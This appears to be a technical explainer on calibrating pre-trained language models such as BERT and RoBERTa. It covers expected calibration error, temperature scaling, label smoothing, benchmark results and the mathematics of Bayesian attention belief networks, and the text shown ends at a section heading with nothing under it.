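# Bayesian attention belief networks and mixup as calibration methods for pre-trained language models

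## Confidence, calibration and the standard tests for fine-tuned language models

Bayesian attention belief networks and mixup are two ways of training a language model so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Both apply to classification, in which the model reads a text and picks one answer from a fixed list, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. The model gives its answer a probability, which a user may want to use to decide which cases to send to a person for review. This only helps if wrong answers tend to have low probabilities. Often they do not, and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is usually worst on text from a source that the model did not train on. A Bayesian attention belief network makes part of the model's internal computation random. Mixup blends pairs of training examples together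 with their labels.

### From text to a probability

Developers build a classifier of this kind in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. For BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used models of the late 2010s, the training program hides about 15% of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. During fine-tuning, the model trains further on labelled examples of one task. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) describes the standard method, in which developers add a small output layer to the pre-trained model and adjust the weights of both to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For each training example, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it reaches zero only when that probability is 100%.

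The output layer produces one number, a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can take any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model predicts the answer with the highest probability, and that probability, here 84.4%, is its confidence.

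### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration means agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

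where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

A finite test set cannot settle whether this holds, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. The usual approximation, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

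$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, so bins with more predictions get more weight. Papers usually report ECE in percentage points, and lower is better.

Suppose a classifier answers 100 questions and its confidences fall into three bins:

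| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 32 | 80% | 10 |
| 80–100% | 40 | 90% | 32 | 80% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8 points.

Confidence is too low in the middle bin and too high in the top one, but the ECE of 8 does not show this because the formula discards the sign of each gap. If only 24 of the 40 answers in the middle bin had been right, the classifier would be overconfident, with an average confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 66%. If instead all 40 answers in the top bin had been right, it would be underconfident, with the same average confidence and an accuracy of 82%. The ECE is 8 in all three cases, although correcting the classifier would mean lowering its confidence in the second case and raising it in the third.

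The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. Merging the upper two bins into one that runs from 60% to 100% gives a bin with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%. The ECE drops from 8 to 0 although no prediction has changed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also warns that opposite errors can cancel inside one bin. Narrow bins can contain very few predictions, which makes their accuracy erratic. In Pavlovic's *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), nine example predictions have an ECE of 10.4 with five bins and 17.6 with ten. The ECE rises mostly because one wrong answer with a confidence of 92% then has a bin to itself. ECE figures are therefore comparable only between experiments that use the same bins.

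For a user, the most serious weakness of ECE is that it does not measure how well a classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the table is right 74% of the time. Another classifier could give the same answers with 74% confidence in each. All 100 answers would fall in one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE would be 0, but the confidences would not show the user which answers to check. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the similar example of a classifier that reports 60% for every item because 60% of the items belong to one class. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. Pavlovic notes that some researchers therefore report a second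 measure alongside ECE, such as the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

The cheapest correction leaves the trained model alone. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

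With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 84.4% to 62.9%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted answer and the accuracy do not change.

Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled data; *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) lists ECE as an alternative target. In the 2017 experiments, the method cut ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 for a 110-layer image classifier and from 8.02 to 4.11 for a small classifier of news articles. For those experiments, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution.

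Label smoothing acts earlier, during training. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct answer and 0% for the others. Label smoothing moves a small share $\alpha$ of the probability to the wrong answers, so that with $K$ possible answers the target is

$$q_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct answer} \\ \dfrac{\alpha}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

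With three answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed target is 90% for the correct answer and 5% for each of the others. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on an example keeps falling however far the correct answer's logit rises above the others. Under the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 18, or about 2.9, and rises beyond that point. Label smoothing changes the weights that the model learns, so it can also change the model's answers and its accuracy.

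### The six datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested both corrections on data from new sources. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned models on one dataset, then measured accuracy and ECE on held-out items from that dataset (in-domain) and on a dataset from a different source (out-of-domain).

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In an invented example, "A woman in a red coat is waiting at a bus stop" contradicts "A woman is asleep in bed". The models train on the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has 549,368 training pairs. The out-of-domain test uses Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI), which has the same kind of sentence pairs from a wider range of genres.

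In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. An invented example of a paraphrase pair is "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" The training data are Quora Question Pairs (QQP), from the question-and-answer site Quora. The out-of-domain set, TwitterPPDB, consists of pairs of tweets, which count as paraphrases if they share a link.

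The commonsense reasoning task asks a model to choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. In an invented example, the model should continue "A man leans a ladder against the house. He" with "climbs up to clean the gutter" rather than "pours the ladder into a glass" or either of two other poor endings. Researchers train models on SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) and then test them on HellaSWAG, which contains items filtered to exploit the statistical weaknesses of pre-trained models.

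Desai and Durrett split each published development set in half, kept one half for tuning and tested on the other, which gave test sets of 4,907 to 20,217 items. They computed ECE with ten bins and averaged it over five fine-tuning runs with different random starts.

The standard tests mainly use BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which are old and small, with 110 million parameters each. A model with eight billion parameters, modest by 2026 standards, is more than seventy times larger. The tests still matter for Bayesian attention belief networks and mixup because researchers judged both methods on them. The 2021 trials of Bayesian attention belief networks reused the six datasets, the ten bins and the published baseline figures. *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (Park and Caragea, 2022) also reused them to test guided mixup, a version that selects which examples to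 blend.

### Baseline accuracy and ECE

The two models had the following average accuracy and ECE, in per cent, after standard fine-tuning with no correction. Standard deviations over the five runs are in parentheses. The averages come from Desai and Durrett, and the standard deviations from Park and Caragea.

| Test set | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
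| SNLI (in-domain) | 90.04 (0.3) | 2.54 (0.8) | 91.23 (0.3) | 1.93 (0.5) |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 73.52 (0.3) | 7.03 (2.1) | 78.79 (0.2) | 3.62 (3.2) |
| QQP (in-domain) | 90.27 (0.3) | 2.71 (0.5) | 91.11 (0.2) | 2.33 (0.1) |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 87.63 (0.4) | 8.51 (0.6) | 86.72 (0.2) | 9.55 (0.6) |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 79.40 (0.4) | 2.49 (1.8) | 82.45 (1.2) | 1.76 (1.0) |
| HellaSWAG (out-of-domain) | 34.48 (0.2) | 12.62 (2.8) | 41.68 (1.1) | 11.93 (3.2) |

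In-domain, both models have an ECE below 3 on every task. ECE is higher out-of-domain. For RoBERTa, it rises from 1.93 to 3.62 on the inference pair, from 2.33 to 9.55 on the paraphrase pair and from 1.76 to 11.93 on the commonsense pair. Harder questions alone need not raise ECE, since a model whose confidence fell along with its accuracy would stay calibrated. On HellaSWAG, BERT's accuracy is little better than the 25% expected from guessing. If its calibration error there is all overconfidence, its average confidence is about 47%. On the paraphrase pair, accuracy falls by less than five points, but ECE more than triples.

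Pre-training improves calibration, at least on HellaSWAG, the hardest test. Two older models without pre-training, with 382,000 and 4 million parameters, had ECEs of 40.37 and 19.57 there. On TwitterPPDB, however, they were about as well calibrated as BERT and RoBERTa.

Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa's standard deviation on MNLI, 3.2, is almost as large as the average, so with five runs the rise from 1.93 to 3.62 could be chance. The rises on the other two tasks are too large to be chance. It is also unclear where the standard deviations come from, because Desai and Durrett's tables contain only averages, and Park and Caragea credit the baseline results to them without further explanation. When He and colleagues reran the RoBERTa baseline with the default settings of a common software library, they found much less spread. Their ECE was 2.21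 on SNLI (standard deviation 0.12) and 4.06 on MNLI (0.20), so the rise from SNLI to MNLI looks real. They measured 10.09 (0.49) on TwitterPPDB and 8.80 (0.65) on HellaSWAG, the latter about three points below the original figure. Since the baseline can evidently move by three points without any calibration method, a gain of that size on HellaSWAG is weak evidence that a new method works.

Desai and Durrett report BERT's ECE on MNLI as 7.03 in both tables that include it. Park and Caragea's paper gives 7.09, which is a copying error.

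The half of the HellaSWAG data that Desai and Durrett used for testing is harder than the half they kept for development. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 59.03% and an ECE of 5.71 on the development half, against 41.68% and 11.93 on the test half. BERT's ECE was 2.24 on the development half and 12.62 on the test half. Each half contains 5,021 items, and two random halves of that size would not differ by 17 points in accuracy, so they must hold different kinds of item. Later papers that keep the same split, including those on guided mixup and on preserving pre-trained features, measure calibration on the harder half.

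### What the two corrections achieved

Desai and Durrett then applied temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on in-domain data, and separately fine-tuned new models with label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives the resulting ECE.

| Test set | BERT, no correction | BERT, temperature scaling | BERT, label smoothing | RoBERTa, no correction | RoBERTa, temperature scaling | RoBERTa, label smoothing |
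|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.54 | 1.14 | 7.12 | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 |
| QQP | 2.71 | 0.97 | 6.33 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 |
| SWAG | 2.49 | 0.85 | 10.01 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 |
| MNLI | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 |

Temperature scaling brings every in-domain ECE down to about 1. It also cuts the error on MNLI by about half or more, but lowers it by less than two points on TwitterPPDB and barely changes it on HellaSWAG. The temperatures fitted in-domain are too low for these two datasets. They lie between 0.99 and 1.39, whereas the temperatures that suit TwitterPPDB and HellaSWAG lie between 2.77 and 3.61. BERT's temperature for SWAG, for example, is 0.99, which leaves the logits almost unchanged. Finding the larger value requires labelled examples from the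 new domain, which a user encountering that domain for the first time does not have.

Label smoothing shows nearly the reverse pattern. It raises every in-domain ECE to between 6 and 10, and lowers the out-of-domain ECE in five cases out of six. The exception is RoBERTa on MNLI, where the change is well within the spread between runs. The in-domain increase is probably due to underconfidence, because the smoothed target holds the model's confidence near 90% even on easy examples that it almost always gets right. ECE alone cannot confirm this, since it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Adding temperature scaling to a label-smoothed model made the in-domain ECE worse, for instance raising it from 8.81 to 11.40 for RoBERTa on SWAG. This is strange, since the search could have chosen a temperature of 1, which changes nothing. Desai and Durrett report the effect without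 explaining it.

The fall in RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 is the most striking result in the table, but also the one most exposed to the weakness of ECE. RoBERTa is right on about 42% of the items, so a model with the same accuracy that reported 42% confidence in every answer would score close to 0. Desai and Durrett's plot of accuracy against confidence is somewhat reassuring, because the label-smoothed model follows the ideal diagonal much more closely than the ordinary one. However, the plot does not show how many answers lie at each level of confidence, so most of them could still have similar confidence.

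Park and Caragea report that label smoothing also lowers accuracy. On SWAG, BERT's accuracy falls from 79.40% to 74.91% and RoBERTa's from 82.45% to 79.13%. On SNLI, BERT loses 2.9 points and RoBERTa loses 1.5. Out-of-domain results are mixed, with BERT losing 1.5 points on MNLI and gaining 2 on HellaSWAG.

A follow-up on models of different sizes, *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021), again found that the two corrections helped in different settings. Post-hoc methods, which include temperature scaling, reduced the calibration error of all models in-domain, and label smoothing was effective out-of-domain. Smaller models were calibrated as well as larger ones in-domain, and often better, while larger models tended to be better calibrated out-of-domain.

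## How a Bayesian attention belief network works

Unlike temperature scaling and label smoothing, a Bayesian attention belief network (BABN) changes a computation inside the model. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which each word's representation incorporates information from the other words. Attention sets how much information comes from each word. The input fully determines these amounts in an ordinary transformer, but a BABN makes them partly random, at least during training.

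### Ordinary attention

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this list by each of three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens. The better a key matches, the more its token's value contributes to the output.

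With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the scores are

$$\Phi = \frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each key. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is the score of key $j$ for query $i$. The layer turns the scores into positive unnormalised weights $S$, then divides each by the total for its query:

$$S_{ij} = \exp(\Phi_{ij}), \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} S_{ij'}}, \qquad O = WV.$$

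Together, the first two steps are the softmax function, applied here to scores instead of logits. For one query and three keys with scores 1, 0 and −1, the unnormalised weights are 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Dividing by their sum gives attention weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and the output $O$ is the average of the three values with these weights.

BERT-base has 12 layers, and each layer runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. An input of 50 tokens therefore produces 12 × 12 × 50 × 50 = 360,000 attention weights.

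### Bayesian attention modules

BABN grew out of the Bayesian attention module (BAM), which Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bayesian Attention Modules*. BAM draws each unnormalised weight $S$ at random and then normalises as usual. The draws have to be positive, which rules out the normal distribution. When Fan and colleagues tried normally distributed attention weights in an image-captioning model, training easily broke down with numerical errors. Their preferred choice is the Weibull distribution, familiar to engineers as a model of the time until a part fails. Its density is

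$$p(S) = \frac{k}{\lambda^k}\, S^{k-1} e^{-(S/\lambda)^k}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ stretches the distribution, and the shape $k$ (a single number, unrelated to the key matrix $K$) governs how widely the draws spread relative to their mean. The mean is $\lambda\,\Gamma(1+1/k)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. BAM sets

$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\Phi_{ij})}{\Gamma(1+1/k)},$$

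which makes the mean of each random weight equal to the ordinary weight $\exp(\Phi_{ij})$. Developers choose $k$ by hand for each task, and it is the same for every weight in the model.

As $k$ grows, the draws concentrate around their mean, and in the limit BAM becomes ordinary attention. Some of the published settings are close to that limit. Fan and colleagues used values of $k$ from 5 to 2,000 for ten language tasks. The standard deviation of a weight is 23% of its mean at $k = 5$, the setting for MNLI, and 0.13% at $k = 1{,}000$, the setting for QQP. Half of the tasks had a $k$ of 500 or more. Noise that small can hardly explain any gain on those five tasks, so a gain would have to come from the other part of the method, a penalty described below, or from chance.

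Bayesian methods for neural networks more often treat the learned parameters as uncertain, but BAM instead varies the attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each input. In a reply to a reviewer, published by NeurIPS, Fan and colleagues argue that this is more efficient because BAM needs only one set of parameters, whereas the usual approach needs several sampled copies.

There is also some evidence that randomness works better in the attention weights than in the parameters. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, trained transformers from scratch with each approach. In labelling parts of speech, ordinary training gave an ECE of 3.0 points, normally distributed parameters gave 5.2, and two kinds of random attention gave 2.7 and 2.9. On images of handwritten digits, however, neither kind of random attention improved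 on ordinary training. They also tried letting the spread of the attention weights depend on the input, the main change that BABN makes to BAM, and found no systematic benefit.

### The prior

In *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021) let the model learn a separate shape $k$ for each query-key pair. A BABN can therefore assign almost no uncertainty to how much one word should draw on another, and considerable uncertainty to a different pair.

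"Belief network" is an older term for a stack of random layers in which the draws in one layer affect the distributions in the next. BAM already had this property to some degree, because each layer computes its queries and keys from the previous layer's output, which depends on the previous layer's draws. BABN adds a second, non-random connection between the layers.

The model has two distributions over the weights $S$. The prior describes which weights are plausible before the model takes the queries into account. For each layer $l$ it is a gamma distribution, another distribution over positive numbers, with shape $\alpha^l$ and a constant rate $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha^l/\beta$. The shape comes from the keys:

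$$\alpha^l = \text{softmax}\bigl(f^l_{\eta,2}(\text{ReLU}(f^l_{\eta,1}(K^l)))\bigr).$$

Here $f^l_{\eta,1}$ and $f^l_{\eta,2}$ are small linear layers with learned parameters $\eta$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula doesn't include the query, so each token gets one level of importance that all queries share. Gamma distributions suit this role because normalising gamma draws with the same rate produces a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for proportions that add up to one.

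### The approximate posterior

The posterior is the distribution of the weights given both the input and the correct answer. It has no usable formula in a deep network, so BABN trains an approximation to it, built from Weibull distributions. Both the choice of the Weibull and the three reasons for it come from a model for finding topics in documents, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented in *WHAI*:

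- Weibull and gamma distributions have similar densities. Both can be strongly skewed, with many values near zero.
- A Weibull draw is a simple function of uniform noise. The training program can therefore work out how a small change in $k$ or $\lambda$ would have changed the draw, and from there how it would have changed the loss. Gamma draws have no such simple formula.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a Weibull and a gamma distribution, a measure of how far the first departs from the second, has an exact formula.

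The 2018 paper also reports that the Weibull fits a gamma distribution well only if the gamma's shape is neither very large nor close to zero. In a BABN, the softmax makes the prior shapes add up to one across the keys, so with 50 tokens the average shape is 0.02, which is too small for the Weibull to match the prior closely. The true posterior may have larger shapes, so it is hard to tell how much this mismatch matters.

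The shape and scale of the Weibull distributions in layer $l$ are

$$k^l = \rho \ln\bigl[1+\exp(f^l_{\phi,1}(h^l))\bigr] + \exp(\Phi^l),$$

$$\lambda^l = \sigma \ln\bigl[1+\exp(f^l_{\phi,2}(h^l))\bigr] + \frac{\exp(\Phi^l)}{\Gamma(1+1/k^l)}.$$

Each is a sum of two parts. The part with $\exp(\Phi^l)$ depends on the scores in the current layer, and through them on the random draws in all earlier layers. The other part depends on $h^l$, which is not random. The functions $f^l_{\phi,1}$ and $f^l_{\phi,2}$ are again linear layers with learned parameters $\phi$, and $\ln[1+\exp(\cdot)]$ makes their output positive. The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ set how much the non-random part contributes. Zhang, Fan and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at one millionth throughout and report that any $\rho$ from 1 to 4 gives similar results. With $\sigma = 0$, the mean of each weight is exactly $\exp(\Phi^l)$, as in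 BAM.

The non-random quantities form a chain that runs backwards through the $L$ layers:

$$h^{L+1} = \text{softmax}(\Phi^1), \qquad h^l = \ln\bigl[1+\exp(f^l_{\phi,3}(h^{l+1}))\bigr].$$

The chain starts from the ordinary attention weights of the first layer, which the model can compute before it draws any noise. It then runs from the last layer to the first. Zhang, Fan and colleagues call this chain the deterministic upward path, and they call the sequence of random draws from the first layer to the last the stochastic downward path. The terms "upward" and "downward" come from diagrams of topic models, which put the data at the bottom. In the 2018 topic model, the upward path starts from the data to be explained, which are the document's word counts. In a BABN, the correct answer is what needs to be explained, and the upward path does not contain it.

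The final step is to draw the weights. For each one, the program picks a random number $\epsilon$ and computes

$$S = \lambda\,\bigl(-\ln(1-\epsilon)\bigr)^{1/k}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $S$ has exactly the intended Weibull distribution. The layer normalises the draws for each query and uses them as weights to average the values. The next layer computes its scores from the result. Each head has its own draws.

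### One query and three keys

In the earlier example, with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and $\rho = \sigma = 0$, the shape is $k = \exp(\Phi)$ and the scale is $\lambda = \exp(\Phi)/\Gamma(1+1/k)$. Suppose the noise is 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Key | Score | Shape $k$ | Scale $\lambda$ | Noise $\epsilon$ | Draw $S$ | Sampled weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 3.056 | 0.3 | 2.091 | 56.0% | 66.5% |
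| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.609 | 43.1% | 24.5% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.9% | 9.0% |

For key 1, $-\ln(0.7)$ is 0.357. Raising this to the power 1/2.718 gives 0.684, and multiplying by 3.056 gives 2.091. In this draw, the second key receives nearly twice its ordinary share and the third receives almost nothing.

Keys with low scores have the noisiest weights. The standard deviation is 40% of the mean for key 1, 100% for key 2 and about 360% for key 3. Half of the draws for key 3 are below 0.032, but rare, very large draws raise its mean to 0.368. When one of these large draws occurs, the query attends mostly to a token that it would normally almost ignore.

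A positive $\rho$ limits this effect by adding to every shape. If $\rho$ is 1.5 and the linear layer outputs zero, the addition is 1.5 × ln 2, or 1.04, and the standard deviations fall to 30%, 51% and 72% of the mean. This probably explains why accuracy dropped from 66.92% to 44.62% when Zhang, Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero in a model that answers questions about images. They take the drop as evidence that the upward path is useful, but it may only show that the shapes need a lower bound.

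In the same test, setting $\sigma$ to zero instead of one millionth hardly changed the accuracy, but it lowered a score for the quality of the uncertainty estimates from 72.21 to 69.99. This is surprising because adding one millionth makes no practical difference to scales like those in the table. It may matter where a score is so low that the scale would otherwise round to zero, since the training objective contains the logarithm of $\lambda$.

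The formula for $k$ also makes the amount of noise depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to all the scores for a query leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 5, 4 and 3 still give 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. But with $\rho = 0$, the shapes become 148, 55 and 20, and the standard deviations shrink to between 1% and 6% of the mean. Ordinary pre-training does not directly favour one overall level of scores over another, so the amount of noise at the start of fine-tuning is partly arbitrary. BAM does not have this problem, because its $k$ does not depend on the scores.

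### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for an input $x$, averaged over all possible attention weights. This average is too hard to compute, so BABN maximises a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(S)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, S)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(S)\,\|\,p_\eta(S)\bigr).$$

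$q_\phi$ is the approximate posterior, $p_\eta$ is the prior, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the rest of the network. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws of $S$ from $q_\phi$. The first term is the negative cross-entropy loss, calculated with random attention weights. The second term penalizes $q_\phi$ for moving away from the prior. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors, so raising the bound either improves the predictions or brings the approximate posterior closer to the true one.

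For one weight, the penalty is

$$\text{KL} = \frac{\gamma\alpha}{k} - \alpha\ln\lambda + \ln k + \beta\lambda\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right) - \gamma - 1 - \alpha\ln\beta + \ln\Gamma(\alpha)$$

where $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. When $k$, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all 1, the Weibull and the gamma are the same distribution and the formula correctly gives zero. The 2018 paper prints it with every sign reversed, which would make the divergence negative, and that is impossible.

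The term $\ln k$ penalises the model for removing its noise. For a weight with a mean of 1, a prior shape of 1/3 and a rate of 0.01 (the value Fan and colleagues used for language models), the divergence is 1.1 at $k = 1$ and 7.9 at $k = 1{,}000$. In BAM the penalty cannot affect the relative spread, since $k$ is fixed. In a BABN it lowers the learned shapes and keeps the attention weights random even where the cross-entropy term would favour steadier ones.

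The exact formula applies to one layer at a time, given the draws in the layers before it. The program therefore makes one set of draws per training example, computes each layer's divergence and adds up the results. Fan and colleagues found that training was very unstable when they estimated the divergence entirely from random draws.

Both papers anneal the penalty, multiplying it by a factor that rises to one during training so that the prior has less influence at first. While the factor is below one, the objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Fan and colleagues describe the factor as starting from a small value, but the formula in their algorithm starts it at one half. They also switch annealing off for pre-trained language models, reasoning that these have already learned useful attention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues say they anneal the penalty, but they do not give a schedule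 or say whether they also switch annealing off for pre-trained models.

How far this counts as Bayesian inference is open to dispute. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020) objected that the approximate posterior is computed without the correct answer and so can never reach the true posterior. The reviewer suggested using it as the prior as well, which would reduce the penalty to zero. Fan and colleagues replied that a distribution that needed the answer would be useless at test time, and that the penalty helps by limiting overfitting (regularisation). In tests on three citation networks, removing the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which satisfied the reviewer. The effect is small, since the standard deviation between runs with the penalty was 0.3 points or more, and the tests did not measure calibration.

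The objection applies equally to BABN. Zhang, Fan and colleagues reply that the input itself carries information about the correct answer. This is true of easy inputs, but the argument is weakest for ambiguous ones, where a user most needs a good estimate of uncertainty.

### Converting a pre-trained model

Developers can convert an ordinary pre-trained model into a BABN instead of pre-training one from scratch. They load the model's weights, including the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, and add the small linear layers for the prior, the shapes and scales, and the upward path. The mean of each random attention weight is almost exactly the ordinary attention weight, so the converted model starts with its pre-trained attention plus noise. Fine-tuning then adjusts the old and new parameters together.

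For the out-of-domain tests, Zhang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for at most three passes through the data, largely following the settings of Desai and Durrett. They measured the extra computation on ALBERT-base, a compact relative of BERT. The number of parameters rose from 11.7 to 12.4 million, and the time per training step rose from 0.26 to 0.41 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for BAM. The 58% increase in step time is noticeable, though Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe the extra computation as slight.

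### Noise without tails

The mathematics assumes noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that this caused numerical problems, so they drew it between 0.1 and 0.9 instead. This removes the lowest and highest tenths of the draws for every weight. In the example, a draw for key 2 then falls between 0.105 and 2.303.

Cutting off the tails also changes the average. Much of the mean of a Weibull distribution with a small shape parameter comes from rare large draws, which the narrower range excludes. In the example, the average draw falls only from 2.72 to 2.69 for key 1, but from 1 to 0.83 for key 2 and from 0.37 to 0.11 for key 3. Normalising these averages gives 74.0%, 22.9% and 3.2%, compared with the softmax weights of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The KL formula still describes the full distribution, so it does not account for this change.

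With $\rho = 1.5$ and an output of zero from the linear layer, the averages for keys 2 and 3 fall by only about 3% and 8%, so the distortion in a real BABN is probably modest. But it always gives keys with low scores less attention during training than the formulas imply. The narrower range also excludes the draws in which attention would differ most from its usual pattern.

### Expected weights at test time

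In the Bayesian account, a prediction is an average. The model should draw many sets of attention weights, compute the answer probabilities for each and average the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y \mid x, S_t)$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_T$ are the draws. Disagreement between them lowers the confidence. Suppose that 14 of 20 draws lead a model to give an answer 95% and the other six lead it to give the same answer 20%. The average is 72.5%.

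For their in-domain language tests, Zhang, Fan and colleagues replaced each random weight with its expected value and ran the model once, a shortcut that BAM also uses. Running the model once cannot reveal disagreement between runs, so the confidence in the example might well be near 95%.

The shortcut removes almost everything that distinguishes a BABN from an ordinary transformer. The expected value of a weight is $\lambda\,\Gamma(1+1/k)$. With $\sigma$ at one millionth, this is almost exactly $\exp(\Phi)$, and normalising it gives ordinary softmax attention. The learned shapes, the upward path and the prior then have no practical effect on the prediction, so a developer could delete the added layers after fine-tuning and get practically the same answers and confidences. Any improvement must come from how the noise and the penalty changed the other parameters during training. In that respect,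 the method is more like label smoothing than Bayesian averaging.

The same choice arises with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Practitioners usually run the network once at test time, with averaged weights. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposes keeping the randomness at test time, averaging the predictions from several passes, and measuring uncertainty by how much those predictions vary. The single pass can approximate the averaged prediction well, but it doesn't provide this measure of uncertainty.

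The out-of-domain results matter most for calibration, but it is unclear whether they rely on the same shortcut. Zhang, Fan and colleagues mention expected weights only for the in-domain tests. Their appendix on the out-of-domain runs describes the models, fine-tuning settings and data split, but not how they computed the test predictions. They probably used expected weights there too, since both sets of tests use fine-tuned language models and they describe sampling at test time only for the questions about images. If so, the out-of-domain ECE figures measure the confidence of what is in effect an ordinary transformer trained in an unusual way.

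A user can sample attention weights at test time. Zhang, Fan and colleagues drew 20 sets of them to estimate uncertainty on the image questions, and later methods such as *UAT-LITE* (2026) sample at test time on text. But the 20 draws all share one set of trained parameters. Sampling this way can capture uncertainty about which words matter in a given tweet, but if the model learned something from fine-tuning on Quora questions that is false of tweets, every draw will repeat the mistake.

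## What Bayesian attention did to accuracy and confidence outside the training domain

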